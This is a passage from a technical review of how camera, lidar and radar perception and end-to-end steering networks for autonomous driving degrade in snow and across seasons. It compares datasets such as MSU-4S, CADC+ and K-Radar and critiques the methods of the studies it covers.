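| Snowy | 44.9 | 52.0 | 54.6 |

The network trained in sun scores 7.6 points lower than the one trained in snow on snowy images, and 6.3 points lower than the one trained under cloud on cloudy images. A change from sun to cloud therefore lowers the score almost as much as a change from sun to snow, so a loss of several points between two fair-weather drives is not necessarily caused by the leaves. However, these results are for a task other than detection, and the sunny and cloudy drives may also differ in season.

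Distance matters more than any of these changes. Within 30 m, all nine combinations score between 85 and 96. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues report near and far road separately because the first few metres of road make up most of the road pixels and are easy to label. A single IoU for the whole image would have hidden most of the drop in score.

### Separating snow from winter

Season and weather always change together in the MSU-4S camera test. Winter scenes have snow and spring scenes have rain, with no clear-weather winter or rainy summer scenes for comparison. The −13.4-point difference therefore combines the effects of falling snow, white ground, bare trees and winter light.

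Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025), in *How Hard is Snow?*, kept the season constant instead. They started from the 74 labelled snowy sequences in CADC, recorded around Waterloo, Ontario, and matched them with clear recordings from the same winter period, some made just a day apart from a snowy one. The same car made both. They call the combined dataset CADC+. For 21 sequences they found no close match and chose a similar place or similar traffic instead, such as another parking lot. They then trained the lidar detector VoxelNeXt to find cars, with these results in AP:

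| Training data | Tested in snow | Tested in clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64.2 | 73.5 |
| Snowy | 67.4 | 69.2 |

These four scores show roughly how much of the loss in snow is due to unfamiliarity. The detector trained on clear data loses 9.3 points in snow, and training on snowy data recovers 3.2 of them. The other 6.1 points remain even after snowy training, so snowy scenes are probably harder in themselves. When Tang and colleagues added machine-made labels for the unlabelled training frames, the total loss fell to 6.6 points, of which snowy training recovered 2.9.

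At Michigan State, by contrast, the snow-trained lidar detector did as well in snow as the clear-weather detector did in clear weather. By the same reasoning, all of that loss came from unfamiliarity. In the Waterloo results, each detector scored 3 to 4 points below the other on the other's data, so snow training had no advantage on equal terms. The MSU-4S asymmetry may therefore depend on the particular recordings, and it is not yet safe to assume that a detector trained in snow will also work well in clear weather. Mixing the data is a better option. In Waterloo, a half-and-half mixture of the same total size, with the extra machine-made labels, came close to the best score in both conditions.

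One reason for the disagreement may be that snow can make cars easier to detect. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) took five lidar detectors trained on clear-weather KITTI data and tested them on WADS-3D, a set of 2,050 labelled scans from very snowy drives in northern Michigan. They sorted the scans by how many laser points came from snowflakes, and all five detectors scored higher as the snowfall got heavier. After they retrained the detectors for CADC's lidar, the same trend appeared on that dataset, though less steadily.

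Filtering out the snowflakes improved AP by 6.7% on average on WADS-3D, so the flakes did some harm, but the upward trend remained. The better explanation is that cars in heavy snow returned more laser points (a correlation of 0.82 with snowfall), while their distance showed no clear trend. Smooth paint can reflect a slanting laser pulse away from the sensor. A layer of snow scatters the pulse in all directions, so more of it returns, and the snow also makes the car bulkier. A few snowy drives past well-placed parked cars could produce a similar correlation, so this explanation still needs a test in which only the snow on the cars changes. The result covers only cars, and snow may not have the same effect on pedestrians.

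Falling snow and snow on the cars can therefore have opposite effects on a lidar score, so the label "snow" does not indicate how difficult a scene is.

### What other winter datasets can measure

Most winter datasets lack either matching clear-weather recordings or suitable labels, so they can't provide a figure comparable to those from MSU-4S. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) describes the original CADC, which has 3D boxes for lidar frames from three days of winter driving. The original lacks the clear-weather recordings that Tang and colleagues added, so it can show how well a detector performs in snow but not how much the snow reduces its performance.

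For *Boreas*, Burnett, Yoon and colleagues (2022) repeatedly drove a route in Toronto from November 2020 to November 2021 with a camera, a 128-beam lidar and a radar. The recordings cover all four seasons, but the 3D boxes come only from sunny weather. The dataset is mainly useful for testing how well a car can locate itself as a familiar road changes.

*Brno Urban Dataset* (Ligocki, Jelinek and Zalud, 2021) added about 90 km of winter driving in Brno to an earlier collection. The boxes in its images come from YOLOv5 instead of human annotators, so a new detector scored against them would be rewarded for repeating YOLOv5's mistakes and penalized for finding a pedestrian that YOLOv5 had missed in the snow. The recordings do show how quickly conditions can worsen. On the last drive, freezing rain almost completely blinded the cameras within minutes.

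Aalto University (2025) released the Finnish winter set in February 2025. It has 1,000 images from suburban and country roads, and its labels cover only the road surface.

| Dataset | Clear-weather counterpart | Labels in snow | Best use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-4S | same route, other seasons | 2D and 3D boxes | detection across seasons | season and weather change together |
| CADC+ | mostly same roads, same winters | 3D boxes | cost of snow for lidar detection | no summer |
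| CADC | none | 3D boxes | detection in snow | no clear-weather score |
| Ithaca365 | same route | road, object outlines, some 3D boxes | road surface under snow | few boxes for 3D detection |
| Boreas | same route, full year | none for objects | finding the car's position | no detection score in snow |
| Brno winter extension | earlier drives in Brno | machine-made boxes | unlabelled training data | no independent answers |
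| Finnish winter set | none | road surface | road edges in snow | no other objects or seasons |

Even Ithaca365 may not cover every season. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues say it was collected over a year and a half, but *Memorize What Matters* (2024) dates its 40 drives from August 2021 to March 2022, which leaves out spring and early summer. Tang and colleagues count only about 1,800 snowy frames with 3D boxes in the dataset, too few to train a modern detector.

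Newer datasets are starting to fill the gaps. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a small camera dataset with four routes, each recorded in fog, rain and snow and in three kinds of difficult light, so weather and place vary independently. Aksoy's *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?* presents a lidar dataset from 14.4 km of snowy driving and describes a planned four-season successor with 300,000 frames, 50,000 of them annotated. It also shows wet snow fouling a car's sensors in 8.5 seconds, an effect that datasets recorded with clean lenses leave out.

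### Finding the road under snow

Detection scores say little about the road itself, whose edges and markings may disappear in winter. An early simulation shows how uneven the damage can be. Hoffman, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *FCNs in the Wild*, trained a pixel-labelling network on summer scenes from SYNTHIA, a simulated driving dataset, and tested it in the simulated fall and winter:

| Test season | All classes (mIoU) | Road | Sidewalk | Lane markings | Cars |
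|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 71.8 | 95.2 | 90.4 | 72.3 | 87.0 |
| Winter | 53.5 | 80.1 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 62.9 |

The network almost stopped recognising the sidewalk, because the simulator renders both road and sidewalk white. The score for cars fell 24 points even though they looked almost the same, which suggests that the network had relied partly on the surroundings to recognise them. Adapting the network with unlabelled winter images did not help (53.1), but the same adaptation raised the winter score of a network trained in fall from 51.9 to 59.6.

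In *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) looked at lane markings in more detail. They simulated German country roads in summer and at three levels of snow cover, with 20,000 frames for each. SCNN, an established lane detector, was 92% accurate in summer, with a point counted as correct if it was within 5 pixels of the true line. In the baseline test, apparently after training on summer images only, it scored 56% in light snow and 4% where snow covered the whole road.

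Training on snowy images brought image accuracy back to 92% in light snow and 75% to 85% on fully covered roads. At a distance of 30 m, 5 pixels in the simulated camera correspond to about 22 cm on the road. The 3D accuracy, which measures the position of the lines in space, was 94% in summer but no more than 28% at any snow level after winter training. A planner needs the position in space, so the recovery is much less complete for planning than it is in the image.

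Gamerdinger and colleagues therefore also tried inferring the lanes from the posts beside the road. On German country roads these stand 0.5 m outside the lane markings, and lanes are 3.5 m wide, so

number of lanes = (distance between left and right posts − 1 m) / 3.5 m.

The software takes posts 8 m apart to mean two lanes, draws a smooth curve through successive posts on each side, and shifts it inwards to where the marking should be. With Faster R-CNN detecting the posts, 3D accuracy on fully covered roads was zero in the baseline test and 73% after winter training. Accuracy with the lidar detector Voxel R-CNN barely changed, from 68% to 67%, presumably because snow changes the colours around a post much more than its shape. In a real winter, ploughed snow may bury some posts, and many roads have none.

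Where there are neither posts nor markings, the car's own path can help locate the road. Alamikkotervo, Toikka and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory-based Road Autolabeling with Lidar-Camera Fusion in Winter Conditions*, treat whatever the car has driven over as road. Their software uses DINOv2 features to compare the rest of the image with that strip. It also uses lidar to find where the ground rises, because a cleared winter road usually lies lower than the snow beside it.

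On the Finnish images, the camera comparison alone produced labels with an IoU of 83.0 against hand-drawn ones. Adding the lidar measurements and a final smoothing step raised this to 90.1. A camera network trained on these automatic labels slightly outperformed one trained on 200 hand-labelled images. The network trained on hand-labelled images had more trouble with indistinct country road edges. The automatic set was far larger, at about 17,000 images, but the method is designed to label many images from a winter drive without annotators. Labelling takes a few seconds per image and uses the car's later positions, so the method can prepare training data but can't guide the car directly.

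The wheel tracks left by other vehicles are also useful on snowy roads. *Tracking the Invisible* (2026) finds them by combining thermal and colour cameras, including in white-outs. Its method learns from 951 original images without hand-drawn labels.

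## Driving in winter with a model trained in summer

Seasonal detection scores, such as those from Michigan State, do not measure whether a car would still follow the road. Many missed objects do not affect steering, but a small steering error repeated in every frame can take the car off the road. In end-to-end driving, a single network turns sensor data directly into steering, so researchers can measure the effect on driving. They train the network on drives from the warmer months, let it steer on snowy roads and count the failures. A group in Estonia did this on a real road, and two researchers in Israel did it in simulation. The real car struggled in snow, but the best simulated car drove almost as well as in summer.

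### What a lidar image contains

In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional network to predict a human driver's steering angle from a single image. The network did not control speed. The training data came from about 460 km of driving on the narrow, mostly gravel roads of Rally Estonia, recorded between May and October 2021. They include heavy rain but no snow or night driving.

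The group trained some networks on camera images and others on lidar images. The lidar on their car can arrange its measurements as an image of the surroundings, with three values per pixel in place of red, green and blue: depth, intensity (how much laser light comes back) and ambient radiation (infrared light from other sources, mainly the sun). All three come from the same sensor at the same moment, so they line up perfectly, which is hard to achieve with a separate camera and lidar.

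The group turned a distance of d metres into a pixel value with

v = 255 · (1 − d/50),

which gives steps of about 20 cm. Anything more than 50 m away gets the value 0. They shrank the camera images to the size of the lidar images so that the same network design could process both.

### Takeovers on a snow-covered road

The test route was a 4.3 km stretch of rally track, which the car drove in both directions at 80% of a human driver's speed. A safety driver took over whenever the car seemed in danger. The group did not count takeovers at junctions or for oncoming traffic. The route is difficult even without snow. The journal version, *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (2023), mentions that comma.ai's driver assistance system failed completely on this route, though it keeps its lane very well on roads between cities.

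The group trained three copies of each main network, and each copy drove the route once in the conditions below.

| Input | Conditions | Takeovers | Distance per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar image | November, no snow | 2, 2, 3 | 2.8–4.2 km |
| Lidar image | February, snow | 19, 22, 34 | 226–425 m |
| Lidar image, sensor moved | May, no snow | not listed | 252–481 m |
| Camera | May, no snow | 2, 4, 7 | 1.2–4.2 km |
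| Camera, colours swapped | November, no snow | not listed | 665–744 m |
| Camera, colours swapped | February, snow | left the road at once | – |

The lidar networks needed 7 takeovers in 25.3 km without snow and 75 in 23.8 km with it, about 11 times as many per kilometre. This difference is clearly too large to be due to chance, although small counts like these do vary. For example, one of the November networks needed two takeovers on one day and none on the next.

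A programming error makes the camera result less certain. In November and February, the software gave the camera networks images with red and blue swapped, so nobody tested the networks in snow with correct colours. Tampuu and colleagues doubt that correct colours would have helped much. In November, the same networks drove about 700 m per takeover with swapped colours but no snow, which supports their view. The swap also barely changes how snow looks, because white and grey pixels have nearly equal red and blue values. Snow therefore seems to be the main cause of the failure, but the error may have made it worse.

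Darkness affected lidar much less than snow did, presumably because the laser supplies its own light. A lidar network trained only on daytime data needed 8 takeovers on one night run and 3 on another. The camera networks, again with swapped colours, left the road immediately.

### Why the lidar networks failed between fields

In winter, the lidar networks drove reasonably well in the forest and along a stretch with roadside bushes, but kept leaving the road between open fields. Tampuu and colleagues point out that the forest provides more depth information. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because a network trained on depth alone struggled in the forest too, and needed 22 takeovers in 1.7 km even in November. A network trained on intensity alone needed only 2 in 8.4 km. One trained on ambient radiation alone did worst, with 19 takeovers in 330 m.

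The group's sample images suggest what went wrong. The intensity image of the road surface changes considerably between summer and winter, while that of the vegetation stays surprisingly similar. The depth image hardly changes, but the road is difficult to make out in it. Snow therefore alters the most useful signal on the road itself, and roads between open fields have little vegetation to steer by. *General-Purpose Deep Learning Detection and Segmentation Models for Images* describes lidar images as almost invariant across seasons. They may look that way to a person, but the networks still needed 11 times as many takeovers.

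Changes other than snow also caused trouble. Before the May test, the group moved the lidar from the centre of the roof to the front, and the networks then did about as badly on bare roads as they had in snow. Shifting the edge of the input image by one pixel, or about a third of a degree, visibly changed the car's position on the road. These networks were fragile in general, so the trial may overstate how much snow would harm a better-trained network.

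Averages hid most of the danger. In snow, the car's mean distance from a human driver's path was 24 to 28 cm, hardly more than the 22 to 25 cm in November, partly because the safety driver stepped in before the car strayed far. The steering was much jerkier, though. The group measured this as

W = √( mean of (ΔP/Δt)² ),

where ΔP is the change in the steering command from one decision to the next and Δt the time between them. W was about 40° per second in snow and 20° in November.

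Over 17 test drives, the distance per takeover had a correlation of −0.76 with the mean steering error on recorded human drives and −0.72 with the jerkiness of the predicted steering. Recordings from the right season can therefore help rule out poor networks before road tests, but they can't replace those tests.

### Changing the conditions in a simulator

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, by Amir Mallak and Alaa Maalouf (February 2026), describes driving conditions by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. Each network learns to drive under a particular combination of these factors and is then tested with one, two or three of them changed.

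The simulator, VISTA, creates its images from real recordings. It calculates where the car has moved, finds the recorded frame taken closest to that position, projects the frame into 3D and redraws it from the car's new viewpoint (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *VISTA 2.0*). The images are realistic as long as the car stays near the recorded path. VISTA calculates the car's motion with a kinematic model, which ignores tyre forces, so snow in the images doesn't make the simulated road slippery.

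Most changes of season reduced performance less than nightfall or a move from country to city did. Performance fell by 15% on average from summer to spring, compared with 31% from country to city and the same from day to night. It fell by 10% when animals replaced cars.

The performance loss from several changes together was not the sum of their separate losses. Moving to the city at night reduced performance by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, perhaps because street lighting makes edges visible again. City, rain and animals together reduced it by 22%, although their separate losses add up to 48%. Season and night were far worse in combination. Networks trained on spring days performed 81% worse on summer nights, and those trained on fall days performed 69% worse.

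These last two figures do not apply to a winter night. The study's table of test conditions includes night only in summer, and winter only by day with snow. The severe losses also come from networks trained in spring or fall, whereas the 31% for night alone comes from summer-trained networks, some of which had much better image features. Differences between the networks may therefore explain at least part of the apparent interaction between season and night.

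### How many conditions the averages cover

Mallak and Maalouf also trained the same small vision transformer in three different conditions, each time on five recordings. These are its success rates, in percent:

| Training condition | One change | Two changes | Three changes | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, dry | 65.48 | 50.04 | 36.25 | 52.4 |
| Winter, snow | 97.95 | 49.14 | 40.49 | 50.9 |
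| Spring, dry | 76.96 | 40.60 | 27.70 | 45.4 |

The paper concludes that training in winter snow gives the best protection against a single change. But only one listed condition, the same snowy country road with animals instead of cars, differs from the winter training data in a single factor. The summer network's 65.48% is an average over five conditions, including night and the city. The winter and summer scores come from tests of very different difficulty, so comparing them gives little evidence about which training season is better.

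The two-change column is more informative about seasons. It includes going from winter snow to a dry road in spring, summer or fall, which changes both season and weather. The winter-trained network averaged only 49% in that column, so winter training did not prepare it well for the rest of the year.

Another of the study's main results is a gain of 11.8 points from using 14 recordings instead of 5, but one of the networks compared was trained in summer and the other in spring. Between the two networks trained in summer, the gain is only 4.8 points (from 52.4% to 57.2%).

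### Features from a foundation model

All the networks in the table above learned their visual features from the driving recordings alone. In *Drive Anywhere*, Wang, Maalouf and colleagues (2023) had already used the same simulator to test driving with image features from BLIP-2, a foundation model pretrained to connect images with text. They left BLIP-2 unchanged and used the driving data to train only a small network that turns its features into steering and acceleration.

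BLIP-2 normally summarises a whole image, but steering requires information about where things are. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the image into a grid and calculated separate features for each patch. For each one, they weakened the influence of distant patches by adding a penalty to the attention scores, which determine how much each part of the image contributes.

In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) noticed that neighbouring and even distant image patches contain much of the same information. They gave the steering network a random half of the patches in every frame, so that it could not depend on any particular one. The table shows the average percentage of a roughly 20-second drive that each car completed before its first failure, over 100 drives. All the networks trained on dry country roads on summer days.

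| Test condition | No foundation model | BLIP-2, all patches | BLIP-2, half the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, spring, dry day | 84 | 96 | 98 |
| Country, fall, dry day | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Country, summer, dry night | 30 | 89 | 92 |
| Country, winter, snowy day | 14 | 96 | 99 |
| City, summer, dry day | 55 | 62 | 82 |

Foundation-model features made the largest difference in snow. Without them, the car lasted less than 3 seconds on average in snow, while performance dropped much less in fall and spring. This suggests that the main problem was snow rather than the change of season itself. With the features, the car did better in winter snow than in a dry summer city. In the later study, a summer-trained network using BLIP-2 similarly had success rates of 99.1% in winter snow and 60.6% in the city.

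The number of changed factors is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, because snow counts as two changes and the city as one. This network's average was higher after three changes (89.8%) than after two (87.6%) because the three-change average covers only three conditions, one of which is the easy snowy road with animals.

"Trained in summer" also means less for these networks than for the Estonian ones, because BLIP-2's pretraining images may well include snowy roads.

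### Why the road and the simulator disagree

The difference in features explains much of the disagreement between the road trial and the simulation. The real camera networks left the snowy road at once, and the simulated network without a foundation model failed within seconds. Both kinds of network had to learn what a road looks like from a modest number of snow-free drives. The road trial took place in early 2022, before BLIP-2 existed, and nobody has yet repeated it with features from such a model.

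The scores also measure different things. An episode in the 2026 study of the five factors lasts 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or 6.7 seconds. The Estonian training drives averaged about 33 km/h. At 80% of that speed, a car covers roughly 49 m in one episode. If takeovers occur at random, the chance of driving 49 m without one is

P = e^(−49/D),

where D is the average distance per takeover in metres. For the lidar networks in snow, with D between 226 and 425, this gives 81% to 89%. A car that needs help every few hundred metres would thus get a respectable score in such short episodes. By the same estimate, the lidar networks scored 98% to 99% without snow, so the simulated 99.1% corresponds to roughly one failure every 5 km. That would still be a very good result in snow, but not proof of reliable driving.

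The simulated task was easier in other ways, since the cars did not face slippery roads and every drive stayed close to a recorded path. VISTA's recordings for these experiments totaled about two hours. If divided evenly among the eight combinations of scene, season, weather and time of day in the table of test conditions, that would be about 15 minutes each, so the winter result may depend on a few snowy stretches.

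Wang and colleagues also found that their network exploited a flaw in the simulation. When the car strays far from the centre of its lane, the simulator has no recorded image for the edge of the frame and fills the gap with black pixels. The network used these pixels as a steering cue, which a real camera would not provide.

The foundation-model features also helped on a real road. On a country test track in summer, two years after the training recordings were made, the network with BLIP-2 followed the lane without crashing, while the network without it crashed 7.3 times per kilometre. The BLIP-2 network hit or came too close to an unfamiliar obstacle in 1 of 50 trials, compared with 46 of 50 for the other network. Mallak and colleagues drove their version in spring, on a park road and in an underground garage. Neither group tested a real car in snow.

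### The running time of the best features

The features that worked best are also by far the slowest to compute. Mallak and Maalouf compared four summer-trained networks, averaging their success over all the changed conditions:

| Image features | Average success (%) | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the driving data | 57.2 | 17 ms |
| DINO | 84.0 | about 40 ms |
| CLIP | 86.4 | about 67 ms |
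| BLIP-2 | 88.5 | 2,355 ms |

A car at 10 m/s travels nearly 24 m in the time BLIP-2 needs for one decision. The simulation advances in steps of a thirtieth of a second, so the simulated cars apparently did not have to wait. BLIP-2 is only 2 points better than CLIP and takes about 35 times as long, so CLIP or DINO would be more practical. Wang and colleagues' real car made about three decisions per second with BLIP-2, which is faster but still slow for driving.

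Using half the patches shortens the main calculation from 2.17 to 1.11 seconds. The times measured by Mallak and colleagues give an overall speed-up of about 1.9 times. They report 2.4 times, but they seem to have added the percentage gains of the separate steps.

Even much shorter delays can impair steering. Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste (2024) tested this with one-tenth-scale cars in *The Effects of Speed and Delays*. A network trained on laps of about 8.3 seconds could keep up that pace with a delay of 49 ms between image and command, but not with 74 ms. Training it to predict the driver's command 100 ms ahead solved the problem at 74 ms. A network trained to predict 200 ms ahead could not complete a collision-free lap at any speed.

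The distance a car covers during the delay matters more than the delay itself. At about 2 m/s, the model car moved 10 cm in 49 ms, on a track 60 to 80 cm wide. A full-size car at 20 m/s moves 80 cm in the 40 ms that DINO needs. Driving more slowly shortens this distance but can cause other errors. With a network trained on fast laps, the car hit the wall twice in ten laps at its usual speed. When it drove slowly, it turned too early and hit the wall 16 times.

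## Radar detectors trained in fair weather and tested in snow

Radar loses much less of its signal in bad weather than cameras or lidar do, so engineers often propose it for driving in snow. But radar detectors are also trained models, so their performance can depend on the weather in their training data. In 2024, researchers from Bosch and the University of Stuttgart found that detectors trained only on fair-weather recordings scored far lower in snow than detectors trained on the same amount of mixed-weather data.

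### Why snow scatters light and lets radio waves through

A snowflake disturbs a wave most when it is large compared with the wavelength. *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) gives the wavelength of lidar light as 850 to 1,550 nanometres and that of car radar as about 4 mm. A flake 2 mm across is therefore more than a thousand wavelengths wide for lidar, but only half a wavelength wide for radar. The flake blocks the laser beam and scatters some of its light back to the sensor, so the lidar records the flake as a point in mid-air. Most of the radar wave continues past the flake to a car behind it.

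Snow can also remove real lidar points. The weather survey by Zhang and colleagues describes tests in Finland and Sweden in which snow whirled up by a leading car and by the test car left holes in the point cloud, ahead and behind.

Radar does lose some power. The survey puts the loss at about 6 decibels per kilometre in snowfall of 10 mm an hour, and higher in wet snow, which absorbs more. For a car 100 m ahead, the wave travels 200 m and loses 1.2 decibels, so

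P_snow / P_clear = 10^(−0.12) ≈ 0.76.

A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a 24% loss is equivalent to moving the car from 100 m to 107 m away in clear air.

Snow that sticks to the sensors is a bigger problem. During the K-Radar recordings, heavy snow covered the front camera, lidar and radar after five minutes of driving, and sleet froze on the front of the lidar. The lidar missed some of the cars ahead in heavy snow and sleet, but still measured them in rain and light snow. The worst lidar losses in this dataset therefore come largely from a covered window, which a wiper might clear.

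### The evidence that radar copes with snow

The K-Radar dataset, from the South Korean university KAIST, has 35,000 frames from 58 recordings, most about a minute long. The recordings cover seven conditions: normal, overcast, fog, rain, sleet, light snow and heavy snow (over 1 cm an hour). The "4D" radar measures height as well as distance, horizontal angle and speed, and the dataset stores the returned power for every cell in this four-dimensional grid. RTNH, the detector published with the dataset, uses only the 10% of cells with the most power to detect vehicles.

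Paek and colleagues compared RTNH with PointPillars, a lidar detector of similar structure. They scored each box both in 3D and by its footprint seen from above. From normal weather to heavy snow, RTNH's footprint AP fell from 58.5 to 56.6, while PointPillars' fell from 56.6 to 30.8.

However, both detectors were trained on all seven conditions, and the training and test sets contained frames from the same recordings. At ten frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical. The comparison shows that radar data from heavy snow contain enough information to find cars, but not how a detector performs in snow that was not in its training data.

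### Two training sets of equal size

In *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions*, Zhang, Abdulatif and colleagues (2024) re-split K-Radar into 44 recordings for training and 14 for testing, with no recording in both sets. They then trained two 3D detectors, RTNH and SECOND, on either 8,764 frames of normal weather or 8,764 frames from all seven weather conditions, repeating each run three times.

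The group warns against comparing a detector's scores in two kinds of weather, because the scenes differ. Write S(s→t) for the score of a detector trained in condition s and tested in condition t. A harmful shift from s to t exists if

S(t→t) ≫ S(s→t),

where both scores come from the same test frames. On K-Radar, the detector trained on mixed weather takes the place of one trained only in condition t. These are RTNH's AP scores for sedans:

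| Test condition | Footprint, normal training | Footprint, mixed training | 3D, normal training | 3D, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 32.3 |
| Overcast | 37.1 | 34.7 | 30.2 | 32.3 |
| Fog | 72.0 | 79.7 | 53.2 | 67.1 |
| Rain | 35.5 | 48.1 | 23.4 | 40.6 |
| Sleet | 55.1 | 75.3 | 21.0 | 53.9 |
| Light snow | 18.3 | 83.0 | 17.8 | 81.7 |
| Heavy snow | 11.0 | 40.1 | 0.0 | 17.8 |

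Training in fair weather lowers detection scores most in light snow. The group reports a loss of more than 60%, but this is a difference in AP points (65 for the footprint). Relative to the mixed-trained detector's score, the loss is 78%. In heavy snow, the fair-weather detector's 3D score is zero. Overcast skies make little difference, as expected, because radar doesn't use daylight.

SECOND shows the same pattern, with 20.7 against 87.9 for the footprint in light snow, so the failure isn't limited to one network. Both fair-weather detectors scored zero on buses and trucks in sleet and heavy snow.

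### How a detector can fail on a usable signal

The detector trained on mixed weather found most of the cars in the light-snow frames, so the radar must have recorded them. The fair-weather detector received the same data but couldn't detect the cars in it. One likely reason is that the radar points had much lower average power in snow than in normal weather. Zhang and colleagues, who measured this difference, suspect that ice or snow had covered the sensor.

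Suppose a layer of wet snow on the radar lets half the power through. The wave crosses the layer on the way out and on the way back, so every echo falls to a quarter of its usual power. The ranking of the cells by power stays the same, and RTNH still selects the cells that outline a car. But the network also takes the power value of each cell as input, and these values are now a quarter of what they were in training. If the network has learned to associate cars with high values, it may classify this one as background. In this idealised case the snow destroys no information, because multiplying the data by four would restore them exactly.

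A robust sensor preserves the information about the scene, but a model usually needs suitable training data or preprocessing to be robust as well, which means giving the right answer even when that information takes an unfamiliar form.

How the radar data are processed also seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Bosch's own recordings from eight German cities, which include rain but no snow. There, detectors trained in normal weather did at least as well in rain as those trained in rain, while the rain-trained RTNH lost about 7 points of 3D AP in normal weather. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 60,000 frames did not remove the loss. Fair-weather training therefore transferred better, the reverse of the MSU-4S lidar results. K-Radar's method always keeps a fixed share of the cells, however few contain an object, while Bosch's picks out local peaks. Zhang and colleagues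 suggest that this difference, along with K-Radar's smaller size, may help explain why the two datasets gave different results.

### How much of the loss is due to snow

The K-Radar experiment changed the location as well as the weather. All the normal-weather recordings come from the city of Daejeon, and all the recordings in fog, rain, sleet and snow come from Gangwon, a province with heavy snowfall. Therefore, only the mixed-trained detector had Gangwon roads in its training data.

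A change of roads probably explains only a minor part of the 65 points lost in light snow. Fog allows a rough check because it has a negligible effect on radar waves, according to *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The loss in fog should therefore come mostly from the unfamiliar place, and it was only 8 points for the footprint and 14 in 3D. In Bosch's data, training on highways instead of city streets lowered performance in the city by about 9 points.

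The small number of recordings is a more serious concern. K-Radar has seven recordings of heavy snow and four of light snow. Two of the light-snow recordings show city streets by day, and the other two show a highway at night. If one recording from a pair was used for training and the other for testing, the detector trained on mixed weather may have been tested on a road it was trained on, which would inflate its score of 83.0. Only two recordings are overcast, so the reassuring overcast result must come from a single recording of at most a minute. If that recording was the one from Daejeon, the detector trained in fair weather was also tested in a city included in its training data.

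The recordings also differ in traffic: *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (Hamilton and Heckman, 2026) lists 1.7 labelled objects per frame for one light-snow recording and 7.4 for a normal highway. Light traffic may explain why the mixed-trained detector scored 83.0 in light snow and only 32.8 in normal weather. It can't explain why two detectors differ so much on the same frames, but it makes the size of that gap uncertain, because with so few cars, missing one throughout a recording can remove a large share of the score.

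The score of zero in heavy snow may be partly due to label errors. Where a car was missing from the lidar data, annotators placed the box using the radar image and a dashcam, and took the height from a preset value for that type of vehicle. If a box 1.5 m tall has a perfect footprint but sits 0.9 m too high, its 3D overlap (IoU) is only 0.25. *Wavelet-based Multi-View Fusion of 4D Radar Tensor and Camera* (2025) mentions that a later revision of the labels corrected object heights and added missing objects. The footprint scores of 11.0 and 40.1 are therefore more reliable evidence for heavy snow.

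### Later detectors with snow in their training data

Most work since then uses K-Radar's original split, in which every kind of weather appears in training. These are 3D AP scores for sedans with a required overlap of 0.3, mostly as Peng and colleagues compiled them:

| Detector | Sensors | Normal | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTNH | radar | 49.9 | 41.5 | 50.6 | 44.5 |
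| PointPillars | lidar | 52.3 | 22.7 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
| VoxelNeXt | lidar | 69.9 | 37.2 | 83.3 | 52.6 |
| 3D-LRF | radar, lidar | 81.2 | 49.5 | 87.9 | 67.2 |
| ASF | radar, lidar | 86.6 | 80.0 | 88.8 | 77.5 |
| ASF | radar, lidar, camera | 87.0 | 80.0 | 88.6 | 77.4 |

VoxelNeXt, a stronger lidar detector, beats the radar baseline even in heavy snow, so the original result depended as much on the choice of PointPillars as on lidar itself. Radar-only detection has also improved. *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 16.7% over the K-Radar baseline and better results than several lidar detectors in bad weather.

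Combining radar and lidar works best. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, trained ASF on all seven combinations of camera, radar and lidar so that it still works when one sensor fails. Adding the camera barely improves its performance in snow.

An extra sensor can even do harm, as dark images did in the simulated fusion tests. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two radar-lidar detectors. On recordings where snow, rain or fog hid the whole image, the footprint AP (at an overlap of 0.5) fell from 59.0 to 55.6 for L4DR and from 38.8 to 25.4 for 3D-LRF. Their remedy estimates a reliability R between 0 and 1 for each part of the image and scales the camera features F accordingly:

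F′ = F · (0.2 + 0.8 · R).

With this weighting, the two detectors scored 59.0 and 38.4, about the same as without a camera. On partly covered images they scored 1.5 to 4 points higher than without a camera, so the clear regions were still useful.

### Later detectors without snow in their training data

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, excluded some kinds of weather from training. The table compares their results for L4DR with those of Park and colleagues, who trained L4DR on all conditions. The scores are footprint AP at an overlap of 0.5.

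| L4DR's training weather | Normal | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven conditions | 76.8 | 80.9 | 53.8 |
| Normal, rain and sleet | 68.3 | 74.8 | 31.7 |
| Normal and light snow | 71.6 | – | 30.6 |

L4DR does well in light snow without having been trained on it, but its score drops by 22 points in heavy snow. Some of that drop has other causes, since the score in normal weather also falls by 8.5 points and the original split uses some of the same recordings for training and testing. Training on light snow was no better preparation for heavy snow than training on rain and sleet.

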